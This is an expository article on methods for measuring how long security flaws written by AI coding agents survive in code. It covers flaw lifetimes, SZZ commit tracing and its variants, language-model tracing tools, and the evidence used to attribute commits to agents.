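# Measuring how long security flaws written by AI coding agents stay in code

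## What has to be measured, and the dates in the life of a flaw

Coding agents are AI systems that edit a software project's code and submit the changes, with or without close human supervision. Like human programmers, they sometimes write vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a security property of the software, such as by reading files that should be private. To estimate how long such flaws last in code that people wrote, software engineers trace each repaired flaw back to the change that introduced it, usually with a method called SZZ. They then analyze the resulting dates with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Whether these methods can also show how long agent-written flaws go unnoticed depends first on which dates have been recorded.

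Some flaws stay in code for ten years or more. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed a decade of public vulnerability records and found that, between July and October 2026, reports of serious bugs at least ten years old arrived at 6 to 11 times the previous year's monthly rate. People wrote those bugs, since coding agents did not exist at the time. The increase coincides with a steep improvement in AI systems that search for flaws, though few records identify the tool that found the flaw. A flaw's lifetime therefore depends on how hard people and machines look for it, as well as on who wrote it.

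### Repositories, commits and agents

A repository is a project's folder together with the revision history of every file in it. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. Git, the program that tracks these changes, gives each commit a unique identifier and records who made it and when. Developers usually commit to a branch, which is a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the main version. If the project's maintainers accept it, they merge the changes. Users generally receive them later in a release, a packaged version that may contain months of merged work.

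How maintainers merge a pull request affects what a researcher can see afterwards. According to GitHub's *Pull request merges*, an ordinary merge keeps every commit from the branch, while a squash merge combines them into one new commit on the main branch. After a squash merge, ten commits made over a week, some by an agent and some by the person correcting it, appear there as one change with one date.

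According to Git's manual, the command git blame shows the commit that last modified each line of a file. If a programmer only re-indents a line, the output shows that commit instead of the original one. Blame is still the usual starting point for finding where a flaw came from.

The Copilot cloud agent is one example of a coding agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer assigns it a task. It then works on a branch in its own temporary environment, writes the commits and their messages, and can open a pull request. An AI assistant inside a programmer's editor leaves much less of a record, because the programmer makes the commit and any decisions from the session are lost unless someone commits them.

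An advisory is a public record of a vulnerability. Many advisories carry a CVE number, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. GitHub's advisories list the range of released versions that contain the flaw and the first version that fixes it.

### Which records hold which dates

Eight events matter in the life of a vulnerability. Someone writes it, a maintainer merges it, the project releases it, and users install it. Later someone discovers it, someone discloses it publicly, a maintainer merges a fix, and users install the fix.

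The later events do not always come in that order. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers the Java package registry Maven, counts 106 vulnerabilities whose fixed release came out only after disclosure in the US National Vulnerability Database. Until that release, the flaw was public and users had no repaired version to install. A project may also release a fix before disclosing the flaw, so users who update do so as routine maintenance, unaware that the new version fixes a security problem.

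A commit history records three of the eight events: the writing, the merge and the fix. These dates need care. Git stores two for each commit. According to Microsoft's documentation, the author date is when someone first made the commit, and the commit date is when someone applied it to the branch. Developers can set both by hand. They can also rebase a branch, which means replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the code. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) points out that rebasing preserves the author date but resets the commit date to the current time, overwriting any earlier reset. Where a pull request exists, its record on the hosting site is the safer source for the merge date.

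Release dates are found on project websites and mailing lists, outside the commit history. Installation dates are mostly unavailable because each organisation keeps its own records, if it keeps any. Installation can come long after release. Lbath and colleagues cite research on large organisations in which a patch for client software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

Discovery is the hardest date to find. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to date the main events for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, using open, machine-readable records. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them, a dated patch for 15.7% and a discovery date for 9.6%. Even 9.6% is an overstatement, because all but one of the 362 discovery dates came from Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, and gave the day Red Hat learned of the flaw. More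 than half of the discovery dates fell after public disclosure. No vulnerability in the set had a recorded date for when someone told the vendor.

These figures cover exploited vulnerabilities, which probably attract more attention than most, so the records for an ordinary flaw in a small project are unlikely to be better. The same study lists the date of introduction as unavailable, because advisories give affected versions without their dates. Lbath and colleagues had the same problem and, although they could establish the age of the flawed code for most Linux kernel records, they could do so for only 2 to 3% of the rest. Finding out when a flaw was introduced requires tracing it in the repository.

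### Three durations from one flaw

Suppose, for example, that a coding agent adds a download feature to a library for web applications. The new code joins a visitor's file name to a folder path without checking the name, so a visitor can read files elsewhere on the server by typing the right sequence of dots and slashes. A hospital uses the library for its patient portal.

| Day | Event | Where the date survives |
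|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent writes the line on a branch | Author date of a commit that the squash merge leaves off the main branch |
| 4 | A maintainer squash-merges the pull request | Main commit history; pull request record |
| 30 | The project releases version 2.3 | Project's release page |
| 45 | The hospital installs version 2.3 | Hospital's own records, if any |
| 400 | A researcher discovers the flaw and tells the maintainers | Private correspondence |
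| 430 | A maintainer merges the fix | Main commit history |
| 440 | The project releases version 2.4 with the fix | Project's release page |
| 445 | The project publishes an advisory | Advisory database |
| 520 | The hospital installs version 2.4 | Hospital's own records, if any |

The code lifetime runs from the commit that introduces the flaw to the commit that fixes it. On the main branch, that is from day 4 to day 430, or 426 days. It is the easiest of the durations to measure because both commits are in the repository.

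The unnoticed time is the part of that period before anyone who could act on the flaw, including attackers, knew of it. Here it ends on day 400, after 396 days, and the flaw was in released software for 370 of them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. If a criminal had found the download flaw on day 150, the unnoticed time would have been 146 days, and quite possibly no public record would ever have shown it.

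The exploitable lifetime is the period in which an attacker could use the flaw. The term comes from Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, a study of vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries. They measure it from when the project releases the flawed code to when an affected client installs the patch. For the hospital, it runs from day 30 to day 520, or 490 days. This is longer than the code lifetime, even though it began later, because the hospital kept running the flawed version for 90 days after the maintainers fixed the code.

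Blessing and colleagues contrast exploitable lifetime with codebase lifetime. They describe codebase lifetime both as how long the vulnerability existed in the source code and as how long someone took to notice it. The two were close enough for their purposes, but in the invented case they differ by the 30 days between discovery and fix, so it helps to keep code lifetime and unnoticed time separate.

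Blessing and colleagues could not observe installations, so they measured from the first affected release to the release containing the patch. By that measure, the download flaw would have lasted 410 days. They found a median of 4.18 years across 201 vulnerabilities in three libraries, but it varied widely, from 1.65 years in GnuTLS to 12.43 in Mozilla's NSS. They treat these figures as lower bounds, partly because many clients keep using old versions. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) uses much the same measure for Java packages.

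Other studies use "lifetime" for different intervals. *An Empirical Study on Virtual Reality Software Security Weaknesses* (2025) uses only events within the repository. It separates the commit that first added flawed code from a later "turning point", and counts the lifetime from the turning point to the final fix. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, could not observe introduction or discovery at scale, so they counted from the first public sign of a CVE, either its publication or the first commit anywhere that mentioned its number. They included only fixes made within a year of publication, and the median lifetime was 34 days. If the library's own fix did not mention the CVE number, and another project that had copied the download code fixed its copy on day 475 and cited the number, the flaw's lifetime in that project would be 30 days, even though the flaw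 had by then been in the library for well over a year.

The medians of 34 days and four years are therefore compatible, because the first measures how quickly projects respond once a flaw is public, and the second mostly measures how long the flaw went unreported.

The date a flaw entered the code can also be wrong. In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub reported that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks before disclosure, and that a fix then takes 4.4 weeks. GitHub acknowledged in a footnote that the first number is probably too high. Advisories often list every version up to some number as affected, and GitHub counted from the earliest of those versions, although the flaw may have entered the code much later. Blessing and colleagues reviewed several hundred entries by hand, concluded that such ranges are almost always wrong, and avoided projects that habitually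 used them.

Because discovery dates are so scarce, most researchers will have to use code lifetime, which includes the time taken to fix a flaw after its discovery, as an upper limit on how long the flaw went unnoticed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to vendors, and found that the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A delay of three or four months hardly matters for a flaw that lasted four years, but agent-written code is much younger. If an agent's flaw lasted 200 days from merge to fix, a delay of that size could account for about half of its recorded life, and a flaw that was found early but fixed slowly would look like one that went unnoticed for a long time.

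### Lines, warnings and vulnerabilities

Researchers also differ in what they track. Some follow lines of code and measure how long they stay unchanged. Others follow scanner warnings, the alerts that tools such as Semgrep raise when code matches a suspicious pattern. A third group follows vulnerabilities that someone has confirmed. All three kinds of study produce survival curves, which are easy to mistake for one another.

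Different measures can give very different results for the download flaw. If a programmer renames a variable on the flawed line on day 200, the line's unchanged life ends after 196 days and blame now points to the programmer's commit instead of the agent's, but the flaw is still present. Suppose also that a scanner has flagged the line since the merge, that nobody has read the warning, and that on day 250 a colleague moves part of the code into another file. The scanner's rule examines one file at a time, so it no longer matches and the warning vanishes after 246 days. Visitors can still read files they should not see, and the flaw stays unknown until day 400.

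The errors can also go in the opposite direction. A harmless line may survive for decades because nobody has a reason to change it. A scanner may flag code that no attacker could reach, and that warning may outlast every real flaw in the project. Some vulnerabilities match no scanner rule, so a study of warnings misses them.

Studies of lines and warnings are popular because researchers can run them on any repository today, without waiting for anyone to discover a flaw. They show how much maintenance agent code receives and whether developers resolve the warnings their tools raise. To learn how long agents' flaws persist unnoticed, however, researchers must measure how long real vulnerabilities stay unknown. That requires a confirmed flaw, a reliable date for its introduction, evidence that an agent wrote it, and some indication of when a person first knew about it.

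## Tracing a fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw

SZZ is named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005 for tracing ordinary bugs. It assumes that the lines a programmer deletes or changes to fix a flaw are the lines that caused it. If so, running git blame on those lines identifies the commit that introduced the flaw, along with its date and author.

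### The procedure on a small example

SZZ has four steps:

1. Find the fixing commits. The original method matched bug reports to commits whose messages mentioned them. For vulnerabilities, researchers can start from the fix that an advisory links to.
2. List the lines that the fix deletes or changes. Git treats a changed line as a deletion followed by an addition, so the deleted lines cover both cases.
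3. Run git blame on those lines in the version just before the fix. The commits it names are the candidates.
4. Discard candidates that cannot be responsible, such as commits made after someone had already reported the flaw.

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that looks up a user by name. This is commit A, on day 0:

```
def find_user(db, name):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
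    return db.execute(sql)
```

The function pastes whatever the visitor typed into a database query. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more query text can change what the query does and read every user's record. This kind of flaw is called SQL injection. On day 100 a programmer renames the database table from "users" to "accounts" throughout the project, in commit B. A researcher reports the flaw on day 250, and on day 260 a maintainer fixes it in commit C:

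```
-    sql = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
-    return db.execute(sql)
+    sql = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
+    return db.execute(sql, (name,))
```

The fix deletes two lines. Blame on the version before commit C gives:

```
A  day 0      def find_user(db, name):
B  day 100        sql = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
A  day 0          return db.execute(sql)
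```

SZZ therefore returns both A and B. Both came before the report, so the filter keeps both, although only A introduced the flaw. Commit B changed one word in a line that was already vulnerable. SZZ finds A only because the fix also changed the line below. If the maintainer had changed only the query line, SZZ would have returned only B. The flaw would then seem to have lasted 160 days instead of 260, and the agent's mistake would be attributed to a person.

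Errors can begin at the first step, identifying the commits that fix bugs. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which SZZ missed about a fifth of bug-fixing commits, while half of the commits it selected were not bug fixes, because developers had mislabelled the reports. Starting from advisories avoids most of the mislabelling but leaves out every vulnerability whose advisory has no link to a fix.

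### When the fix only adds lines

Suppose the agent also writes a function that deletes a stored report, and forgets to check who is asking. Any user who is logged in can delete anyone's reports. The maintainer's fix inserts the missing permission check:

```
 def delete_report(user, report_id):
     report = load_report(report_id)
+    if report.owner != user:
+        raise PermissionError
     report.delete()
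```

This fix deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to blame and returns no commit. Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh, in *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, call commits that SZZ cannot link "ghost commits". They found that between 5.66% and 11.72% of bug fixes in 14 Apache Software Foundation projects only added lines. Nearly half of the 142 such fixes they read added a check, such as a test for an empty value.

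The commit that introduced the flaw can also be a ghost, if it only removed lines. For example, if a programmer deleted a function's permission check, the deletion left no line for blame to find. Rezk and colleagues found that a median of 2.68% of all commits in their projects only removed lines, but they could not tell how many of those caused bugs. Lyu, Kang and colleagues could measure this in the Linux kernel, because its developers record where bugs came from. Commits that only removed lines made up 5.3% of the kernel's history but only 0.7% of the commits that introduced bugs, so this type of ghost is much less of a problem than fixes that only add lines.

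The filter in step 4 also creates ghosts when it discards every candidate commit for a fix. This happened to a median of 5.46% of fixes in the Apache projects, most often because of the rule about report dates. Developers often file a follow-up fix under the original report's number, so the commit that caused the second problem is later than the report and the filter discards it.

When a fix only adds code, the obvious approach is to blame the lines around it. This would work in the example, where both neighbouring lines came from the agent's commit. Rezk and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which lines to blame. Blaming the whole surrounding block gave a precision of 0.358, meaning that about a third of the commits identified could really have caused the bug. Blaming only the code that the variables in the added lines pass through raised precision to 0.753.

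Neither remedy helps if the cause is not in the code near the fix. Suppose only administrators could originally reach the delete function, so it needed no check, and a later commit in another file opened it to all users. That later commit introduced the vulnerability, but it does not appear in the history of the code around the fix.

### What the main variants change

Over twenty years, researchers have modified SZZ many times, mostly to remove false candidates. The table shows how the main variants handle the query example, assuming that renaming the database table meant editing dozens of files.

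| Variant | Change to the method | Result for the query example |
|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | None: the basic method | A and B |
| AG-SZZ | Follows lines between versions with an annotation graph; ignores comments, blank lines and formatting | A and B |
| MA-SZZ | Also skips merges and changes to file permissions | A and B |
| RA-SZZ | Also skips refactorings | None: works only on Java |
| R-SZZ | Keeps only the latest candidate | B |
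| L-SZZ | Keeps only the largest candidate | B |
| V-SZZ | Repeats blame until it reaches the commit that first added the line | A |

An annotation graph maps each line of a file to the corresponding line in the previous version, so a tool can follow the line when it moves. Git blame now does much of this. The rules about comments and formatting exclude commits that changed a line without affecting what the program does. The same reasoning applies to merges and to refactorings, which are meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Detecting refactorings requires a tool that can parse the programming language, and RA-SZZ depends on tools built for Java.

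When several candidate commits remain, R-SZZ and L-SZZ each choose one, which raises precision because most bugs have a single introducing commit. Both selection rules are guesses, and L-SZZ's rule of choosing the largest commit is a poor one in a project where coding agents routinely submit large changes.

V-SZZ is designed for vulnerabilities. Lingfeng Bao and colleagues, who published it in 2022, observed that vulnerabilities are often "foundational", meaning that the code was unsafe from its first version. V-SZZ therefore runs blame on a line to find the commit that last changed it, then looks for the most similar line in the version before that commit. It repeats this with each line it finds until no earlier line is similar enough. In the query example, it traces the line back past the renaming to A.

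V-SZZ can also trace too far back. If the first version of a line was safe and a later edit made it unsafe, V-SZZ could skip that edit and select the harmless original. Data on ordinary kernel bugs give a rough idea of how often each situation occurs. Lyu, Kang and colleagues found 3,115 fixes for which the introducing commit was further back in a changed line's history than a single blame reached. In 1,489 of these, it was the first commit in the line's history, as V-SZZ assumes. In 1,272, it was only one step further back than the commit found by blame. Their own variant, TC-SZZ, returns every commit in the line's history, so it misses fewer introducing commits but also returns many that did not introduce the bug.

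Other vulnerability variants try to handle fixes that only add code. *Back to the Roots* (Hinrichs, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) describes one that blames a single line on each side of every added block and another that blames three lines on each side. The reasoning is that whoever wrote the neighbouring code could have added the check but did not. For *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 125 security fixes and listed the recurring patterns, such as adding a check, enlarging a buffer or giving a variable an initial value. Their more selective method, D-SZZ, uses these patterns to identify the variable that the fix protects, follows it to the statement that uses it unsafely, and blames that statement. For the permission check, it would follow the variable "report" to a neighbouring line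 that uses it and blame that line.

### How often the trace is right

Tests of SZZ measure recall, the share of the true introducing commits that the method finds, and precision, the share of the commits it flags that actually introduced the flaw. In the query example, basic SZZ flagged A and B when only A was right, so its recall was 1 and its precision 0.5. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

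Any such test needs a set of fixes for which the commit that introduced the bug is already known. In early evaluations, researchers read unfamiliar code and decided for themselves where a bug began. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, used the developers' own statements instead. They searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by", followed by a commit identifier. They checked the results by hand, which left 1,930 fixes, and tested 1,115 of them in eight programming languages.

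Basic SZZ found 69% of the introducing commits, but its precision was only 0.39. R-SZZ was the most precise, at 0.73, with a recall of 0.57. That precision is probably too high, because it includes the filter on report dates and most of the fixes had no report. For those fixes, the researchers assumed a report was filed 60 seconds after the last true introducing commit, so the filter could remove every later candidate. This is rarely possible with real report dates. R-SZZ's precision was 0.66 without the filter, and 0.67 with it on the 129 fixes that had real report dates.

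All the implementations failed on the same 311 fixes, more than a quarter of the total. In some, the fix added a guard without changing the faulty line. In others, blame stopped at a "revert", a commit that undoes an earlier change and is therefore listed as the source of the code it restored. In still others, the added lines fixed the flaw and the deleted lines were unrelated.

Those fixes came from 951 repositories, with little more than one fix from each on average. Lyu, Kang and colleagues tested one project in depth, the Linux kernel. Since 2013, its developers have ended bug fixes with a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced the bug, and reviewers check this line along with the rest of the change. The researchers collected 76,046 fixes with these lines. Basic SZZ had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.42, and R-SZZ had 0.45 and 0.59. The table shows the outcome for each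 fix under the basic method.

| Where the introducing commit was | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found by SZZ | 57.66% |
| Some found, others missed | 1.32% |
| Untraceable: the fix only adds lines | 17.47% |
| Untraceable: the introducing commit only deletes lines | 0.47% |
| Further back in the history of a changed line | 4.10% |
| Elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.57% |
| Elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.21% |
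| In a different file | 7.20% |

Fixes that only add lines are the largest single cause of failure, and leaving them out raises the recall of basic SZZ from 0.58 to 0.70. Almost a quarter of all fixes either only add lines or repair a bug that came from a different file, and filtering can't help with either kind. The "Fixes:" lines used as ground truth also contain errors. The researchers examined 383 of them and found that 81% clearly identified the cause of the bug. Most of the rest named a related commit or were too hard to judge.

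These scores predate the use of language models for much of the work, and they concern bugs in general. Vulnerabilities are harder to trace. Hinrichs and colleagues ran 12 versions of SZZ on two sets of vulnerabilities in Java projects, one from the V-SZZ study and one they compiled and checked by hand. No version exceeded 0.60 precision, although the best recall was 0.89. Accepting only commits on which several versions agreed raised precision to 0.75 but lowered recall. A classifier trained on the outputs of all 12 versions reached 0.80 precision with less loss of recall.

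The results depended heavily on the dataset. In *MAS-SZZ*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later ran basic SZZ on nearly the same material and got an F1 score of 0.57 on the older Java set and 0.13 on the newer one. Part of the difference may come from how researchers labelled the older set. Hinrichs and colleagues explain that those researchers used git blame to trace the lines each fix modified back to earlier commits, then checked those commits. A flaw whose origin git blame could not find was unlikely to be labelled correctly, so the set probably overstates the accuracy of methods that rely on blame.

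In the most recent test, Qi and colleagues traced 783 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects by hand, including 557 from recent entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, by examining earlier versions of the code until they found the first that contained the flaw. On those 557, basic SZZ found 42% of the introducing commits, V-SZZ 59% and D-SZZ 73%. Of the commits each method returned, only 18%, 24% and 29% respectively were correct. Each vulnerability had exactly one introducing commit, so even D-SZZ returned about two and a half commits per fix.

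### Language models that search the history

To find where a bug came from, developers read commit messages, search for function names and follow the code into other files. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a language model do the same. The system gives the model the fix and five tools, which display a commit, run blame, search the history for a piece of text, list the changes to a function, and search the whole project as it stood on a given date. The model has up to 15 turns to name one commit as the bug's source. The researchers first removed the "Fixes:" lines and any other text that revealed the answer.

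In one case, the fix was in a Linux driver for storage devices, and blame led to a commit that had only reorganised some function calls. The model identified that commit as a refactoring, searched for the function involved, and traced it to a shared library where a programmer had rewritten the event handling four years before the fix. Basic SZZ could not have found the commit with that rewrite because it was in a different file.

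The tests of AgentSZZ covered about 2,100 bug fixes. Its F1 score was 0.75 on the Linux kernel, compared with 0.51 for basic SZZ and 0.59 for LLM4SZZ, the best earlier method based on a language model. On GitHub projects it scored 0.82 for C and 0.74 for Java. Its lowest score was 0.56, on a set of Apache projects, partly because bugs there often have several introducing commits and AgentSZZ usually returns only one. It found the introducing commit for 64% of fixes that only add lines, which basic SZZ cannot trace at all, and for 37% of bugs that came from a different file than the one fixed.

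A trace took 39 seconds and cost $0.009 on average, so tracing 10,000 fixes would cost about $90. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because running the evaluation once on one of the best models of the time would have cost about $400. A stronger model might do better.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues also examined 50 of the system's errors. In 24, the model chose a plausible commit close to the right one but did not go back to the earliest. In another 11, it stopped at a later related change, such as a refactoring or a follow-up. It failed to look in the right file in 5 cases and gave no answer in 8. The model reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so discarding uncertain answers would not remove most of the errors.

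AgentSZZ was tested on ordinary bugs. Cao and colleagues built MAS-SZZ for vulnerabilities, and it uses the CVE description as well as the fix. One group of model calls identifies the root cause and checks it against the evidence. Another separates the parts of the fix that repair the flaw from the rest and picks the line most responsible for the flaw. A final component goes back through that line's history, assesses whether the vulnerability was present at each commit, and stops at the first one where it was not.

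Cao and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2018-1322, a flaw in Apache Syncope, which organisations use to manage user accounts. Syncope hid sensitive fields such as the answers to security questions, but it let people filter and sort search results by them, so an attacker could work out the answers from the results. Syncope's list of fields to keep out of searches omitted the security answer. The fix changed five files, but only the line containing this list mattered. V-SZZ stopped too early, at a commit that had extended the list from two fields to five, because the line before that change looked too different. MAS-SZZ classified the shorter list as having the same flaw and continued back to the commit that the human labellers had chosen.

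On 100 C and C++ vulnerabilities, MAS-SZZ had an F1 score of 0.74, against 0.71 for V-SZZ. On the older Java set it scored 0.58, against 0.57 for basic SZZ. These leads are small and could come from Cao and colleagues choosing the best of eight language models on the same data. On the newer Java set, MAS-SZZ had a larger lead, with 0.38 against 0.23 for LLM4SZZ, but that score is still poor. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, which does not affect F1. It reports no running costs, and each trace needs many more model calls than a single question would.

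Good commit messages may explain part of the language models' success. Qi and colleagues tested three earlier language-model methods. One of them, LLMBisect, scored 0.66 on kernel fixes but 0.37 on the 557 recent vulnerabilities, some of which had messages as short as "Fixed #2581". Kernel messages are unusually detailed, and in this test they still contained the identifier of the introducing commit. AgentSZZ was tested without that identifier, but many of its test cases came from developers who had explained where a bug began. Its scores could be much lower on vulnerabilities with terse messages.

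### Errors that distort a lifetime

If SZZ identifies the wrong commit, the flaw gets the wrong starting date and possibly the wrong author. For one vulnerability in the text editor Vim, D-SZZ found the right line but stopped at a refactoring two days after the true introduction. A two-day error makes little difference to the measured lifetime of a flaw that lasted years. But if an agent had written the original code and a person had refactored it, the same error would have attributed the agent's flaw to the person. A study that compares agents with people therefore needs more accurate tracing than one that only estimates how long flaws last.

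Larger errors in the date tend to make flaws look younger than they are. A single blame stops at the last edit, and R-SZZ deliberately chooses the latest candidate. At least 35 of the 50 AgentSZZ errors were failures to go back far enough, and Qi and colleagues found the same tendency in LLM4SZZ. V-SZZ corrects for this but sometimes goes back too far.

The version ranges in advisories usually start too early. When Qi and colleagues compared database records with their own traces, 85% of the records listed a first affected version earlier than the one in which the flaw appeared. The largest gap was 9,765 days, or nearly 27 years.

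When the date a flaw was introduced is uncertain, a study can report a range for its lifetime. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) calculates the minimum lifetime from the latest SZZ candidate and the maximum from the earliest. For the query example, that gives 160 to 260 days, and the true value is the maximum. The range is only useful if the true commit is among the candidates, and basic SZZ missed it for more than half of the recent vulnerabilities that Qi and colleagues examined.

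A ghost commit instead leaves the flaw without a starting date, so the flaw drops out of the sample. Missing checks drop out more often than other flaws because programmers usually repair them by adding code, and this uneven loss can skew the average lifetime. Suppose a project has fixed 100 vulnerabilities, of which 80 were faulty lines that lasted 100 days each and 20 were missing checks that lasted 400 days each. If SZZ loses all 20 missing checks, the average lifetime falls from 160 days to 100, and researchers can't detect the error from the remaining data.

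The real loss is probably smaller than in this example, but not negligible. Of the 557 recent vulnerability fixes that Qi and colleagues collected, 87 (about 16%) deleted no lines. The share varied between projects. It was 1 of 101 fixes in the network tool tcpdump and 17 of 125 in Vim. If agents and people leave out checks at different rates, SZZ will remove a larger share of one group's flaws, and the two groups' flaws could appear to have different lifetimes even if their lifetimes were the same.

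## Deciding whether an agent wrote the introducing commit

After tracing a flaw to the commit that introduced it, a researcher has to decide who wrote that commit. Git does not verify authorship. The program that makes the commit fills in the author's name and email address, and anyone can change them or write whatever they like in the message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every sign of an agent in a commit as a declaration that an agent took part, which may be false, and allows that an agent may have taken part without any declaration.

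### Six signals, from strongest to weakest

| Signal | Example | What it shows | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The account "devin-ai-integration[bot]" opens a pull request | The agent's own account submitted the change | A person submits the agent's work from their own account |
| Author email | Anthropic's no-reply address in the author field | The agent's software probably made the commit | The agent commits under the developer's name |
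| Co-author trailer | "Co-authored-by: Claude" at the end of the message | The software or a person credited an agent | Someone turns off the setting, or a squash merge drops the line |
| Branch name | A branch whose name starts with "codex/" | The work probably began in that agent's usual workflow | Someone renames the branch, or a study reads only the main history |
| Free-text mention | "generated with ChatGPT" in the message | The developer reported using AI | The developer does not mention it |
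| Configuration file | A file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Someone prepared the project for an agent | The developer uses the agent without such a file |

The strongest evidence that an agent wrote a commit is a pull request opened by the agent's bot account, because the hosting site records which account opened it. This does not show who wrote each line, since a person can add commits to the agent's branch before the merge. A bot's name in a commit's author field is weaker evidence because anyone can type it there.

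*LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) is a dataset of 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits that credit an AI tool. Farhad and Dass class co-author trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message, as strong signals because the tool writes them. They class developers' own phrases, such as "copilot suggested", as medium signals. Of the functions, 89.2% rest on strong signals and 10.8% on medium ones. The classes reflect the researchers' confidence in each signal, but the researchers did not test how often each one is right.

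Configuration files don't show whether an agent wrote a particular commit. If a repository contains CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, its developers may have used the agent for most of their work or not at all.

Searches for agents' names also match people's names. Segal and colleagues rejected 29 of the 498 advisories they had linked to agents because the only evidence was a trailer crediting one of two human contributors named Devin, one of whom accounted for 28 of the errors. Trailers can cause errors in other searches too. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that a search for "auth", intended to find authentication changes, also matched "Co-authored-by". This created a false difference between changes to agent code and changes to human code, and a search for security fixes could go wrong in the same way.

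### How the marks disappear, and how false ones appear

The single commit left by a squash merge may not keep the original trailers in its message. Rebasing normally keeps each message, but a developer can edit or combine commits while doing it. Rebasing also gives every commit a new identifier, so a list of agent commits taken from a pull request may not match anything on the main branch. When a trace leads to a squashed commit, a researcher should look up its pull request, which often still shows the account, branch name and separate commits.

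Other agent code is never marked at all. A developer may copy a function from a chat window, paste it into a file and commit it as usual. Inline completion, in which the editor suggests the next few lines and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke, normally leaves no record either. The AI's part would be visible only if the developer chose to mention it in the commit message.

Developers can also turn attribution off. According to the blog VelvetShark, Claude Code by default adds a trailer naming the model that helped with the commit, and the setting "attribution": false removes it. A developer can keep personal settings in a local file that overrides the project's shared one, according to Anthropic's documentation. When Claude Code creates the local file, it keeps the file out of the repository. An outsider who finds no trailers therefore cannot tell whether the developers stopped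 using the agent or stopped crediting it.

OpenAI's command-line agent Codex has a similar setting. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, shows how a team can choose the trailer's text or leave it empty to omit the trailer. The setting can also vary with the type of work, as in one of Vaughan's examples, where the agent adds the trailer to commits from an automated pipeline but not to those from a profile for exploratory work. In such a project, the commits with trailers would be a skewed sample of what the agent wrote.

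Some tools use different wording. The settings of Crush, another coding agent, offer "co-authored-by" as the default trailer and "assisted-by" as an alternative, as shown in the source code change *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*. A search for only "co-authored-by" would miss every commit from a developer who chose "assisted-by".

A tool can also add a false trailer. GitHub (2026) announced in March that the code editor VS Code could credit AI as a co-author of commits. On April 16, a member of the VS Code team merged a change to the setting's default from "off" to "all", without a release note (It's FOSS, 2026). The new default credited Copilot on any commit that involved AI, including inline completions. Developers complained that the trailer also appeared on commits they had made without the assistant, and Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's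 *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Copilot trailers from that period are therefore weak evidence that an agent wrote the commit, even though software added them. The commits that Farhad and Dass collected run to September 2026, so some of the signals they treat as strong may be false trailers from VS Code.

A common standard for marking AI work would help identify commits written by agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, call for one modelled on the "Signed-off-by" line, which many projects already use to record that a contributor has accepted their terms. Segal and colleagues propose a field in security advisories that would distinguish generating a fix from reviewing, testing or documenting it. They also recommend that maintainers preserve agent credits when squash-merging commits.

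The project policies that Segal and colleagues describe mostly concern which contributions a project will accept. The web browser project Ladybird accepts pull requests only from its maintainers, while the terminal program Ghostty sets conditions for AI-assisted ones. Strict rules could also make the record of agent use less complete, since developers who fear rejection have a reason to hide that they used an agent. VelvetShark mentions contribution requirements at work as one reason to turn the trailer off.

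### How many agent commits each method finds

Khosravani and Mockus measured how much the choice of signal matters. They searched World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million repositories, for signs of 12 coding tools. They looked for known author addresses, signatures in commit messages, tags added to authors' names, and configuration files.

For Claude Code, they found 850,157 commits up to autumn 2025 by combining the author's address with message signatures. The address alone found 28,154, or 3.3%. They call the address check bot-account detection, although for Claude Code it looks for Anthropic's address in the author field. In a later snapshot, covering December 2025 to April 2026, the address found 4.0%. A study that relied on the address alone would have put about 96% of the detectable Claude Code commits in its human group.

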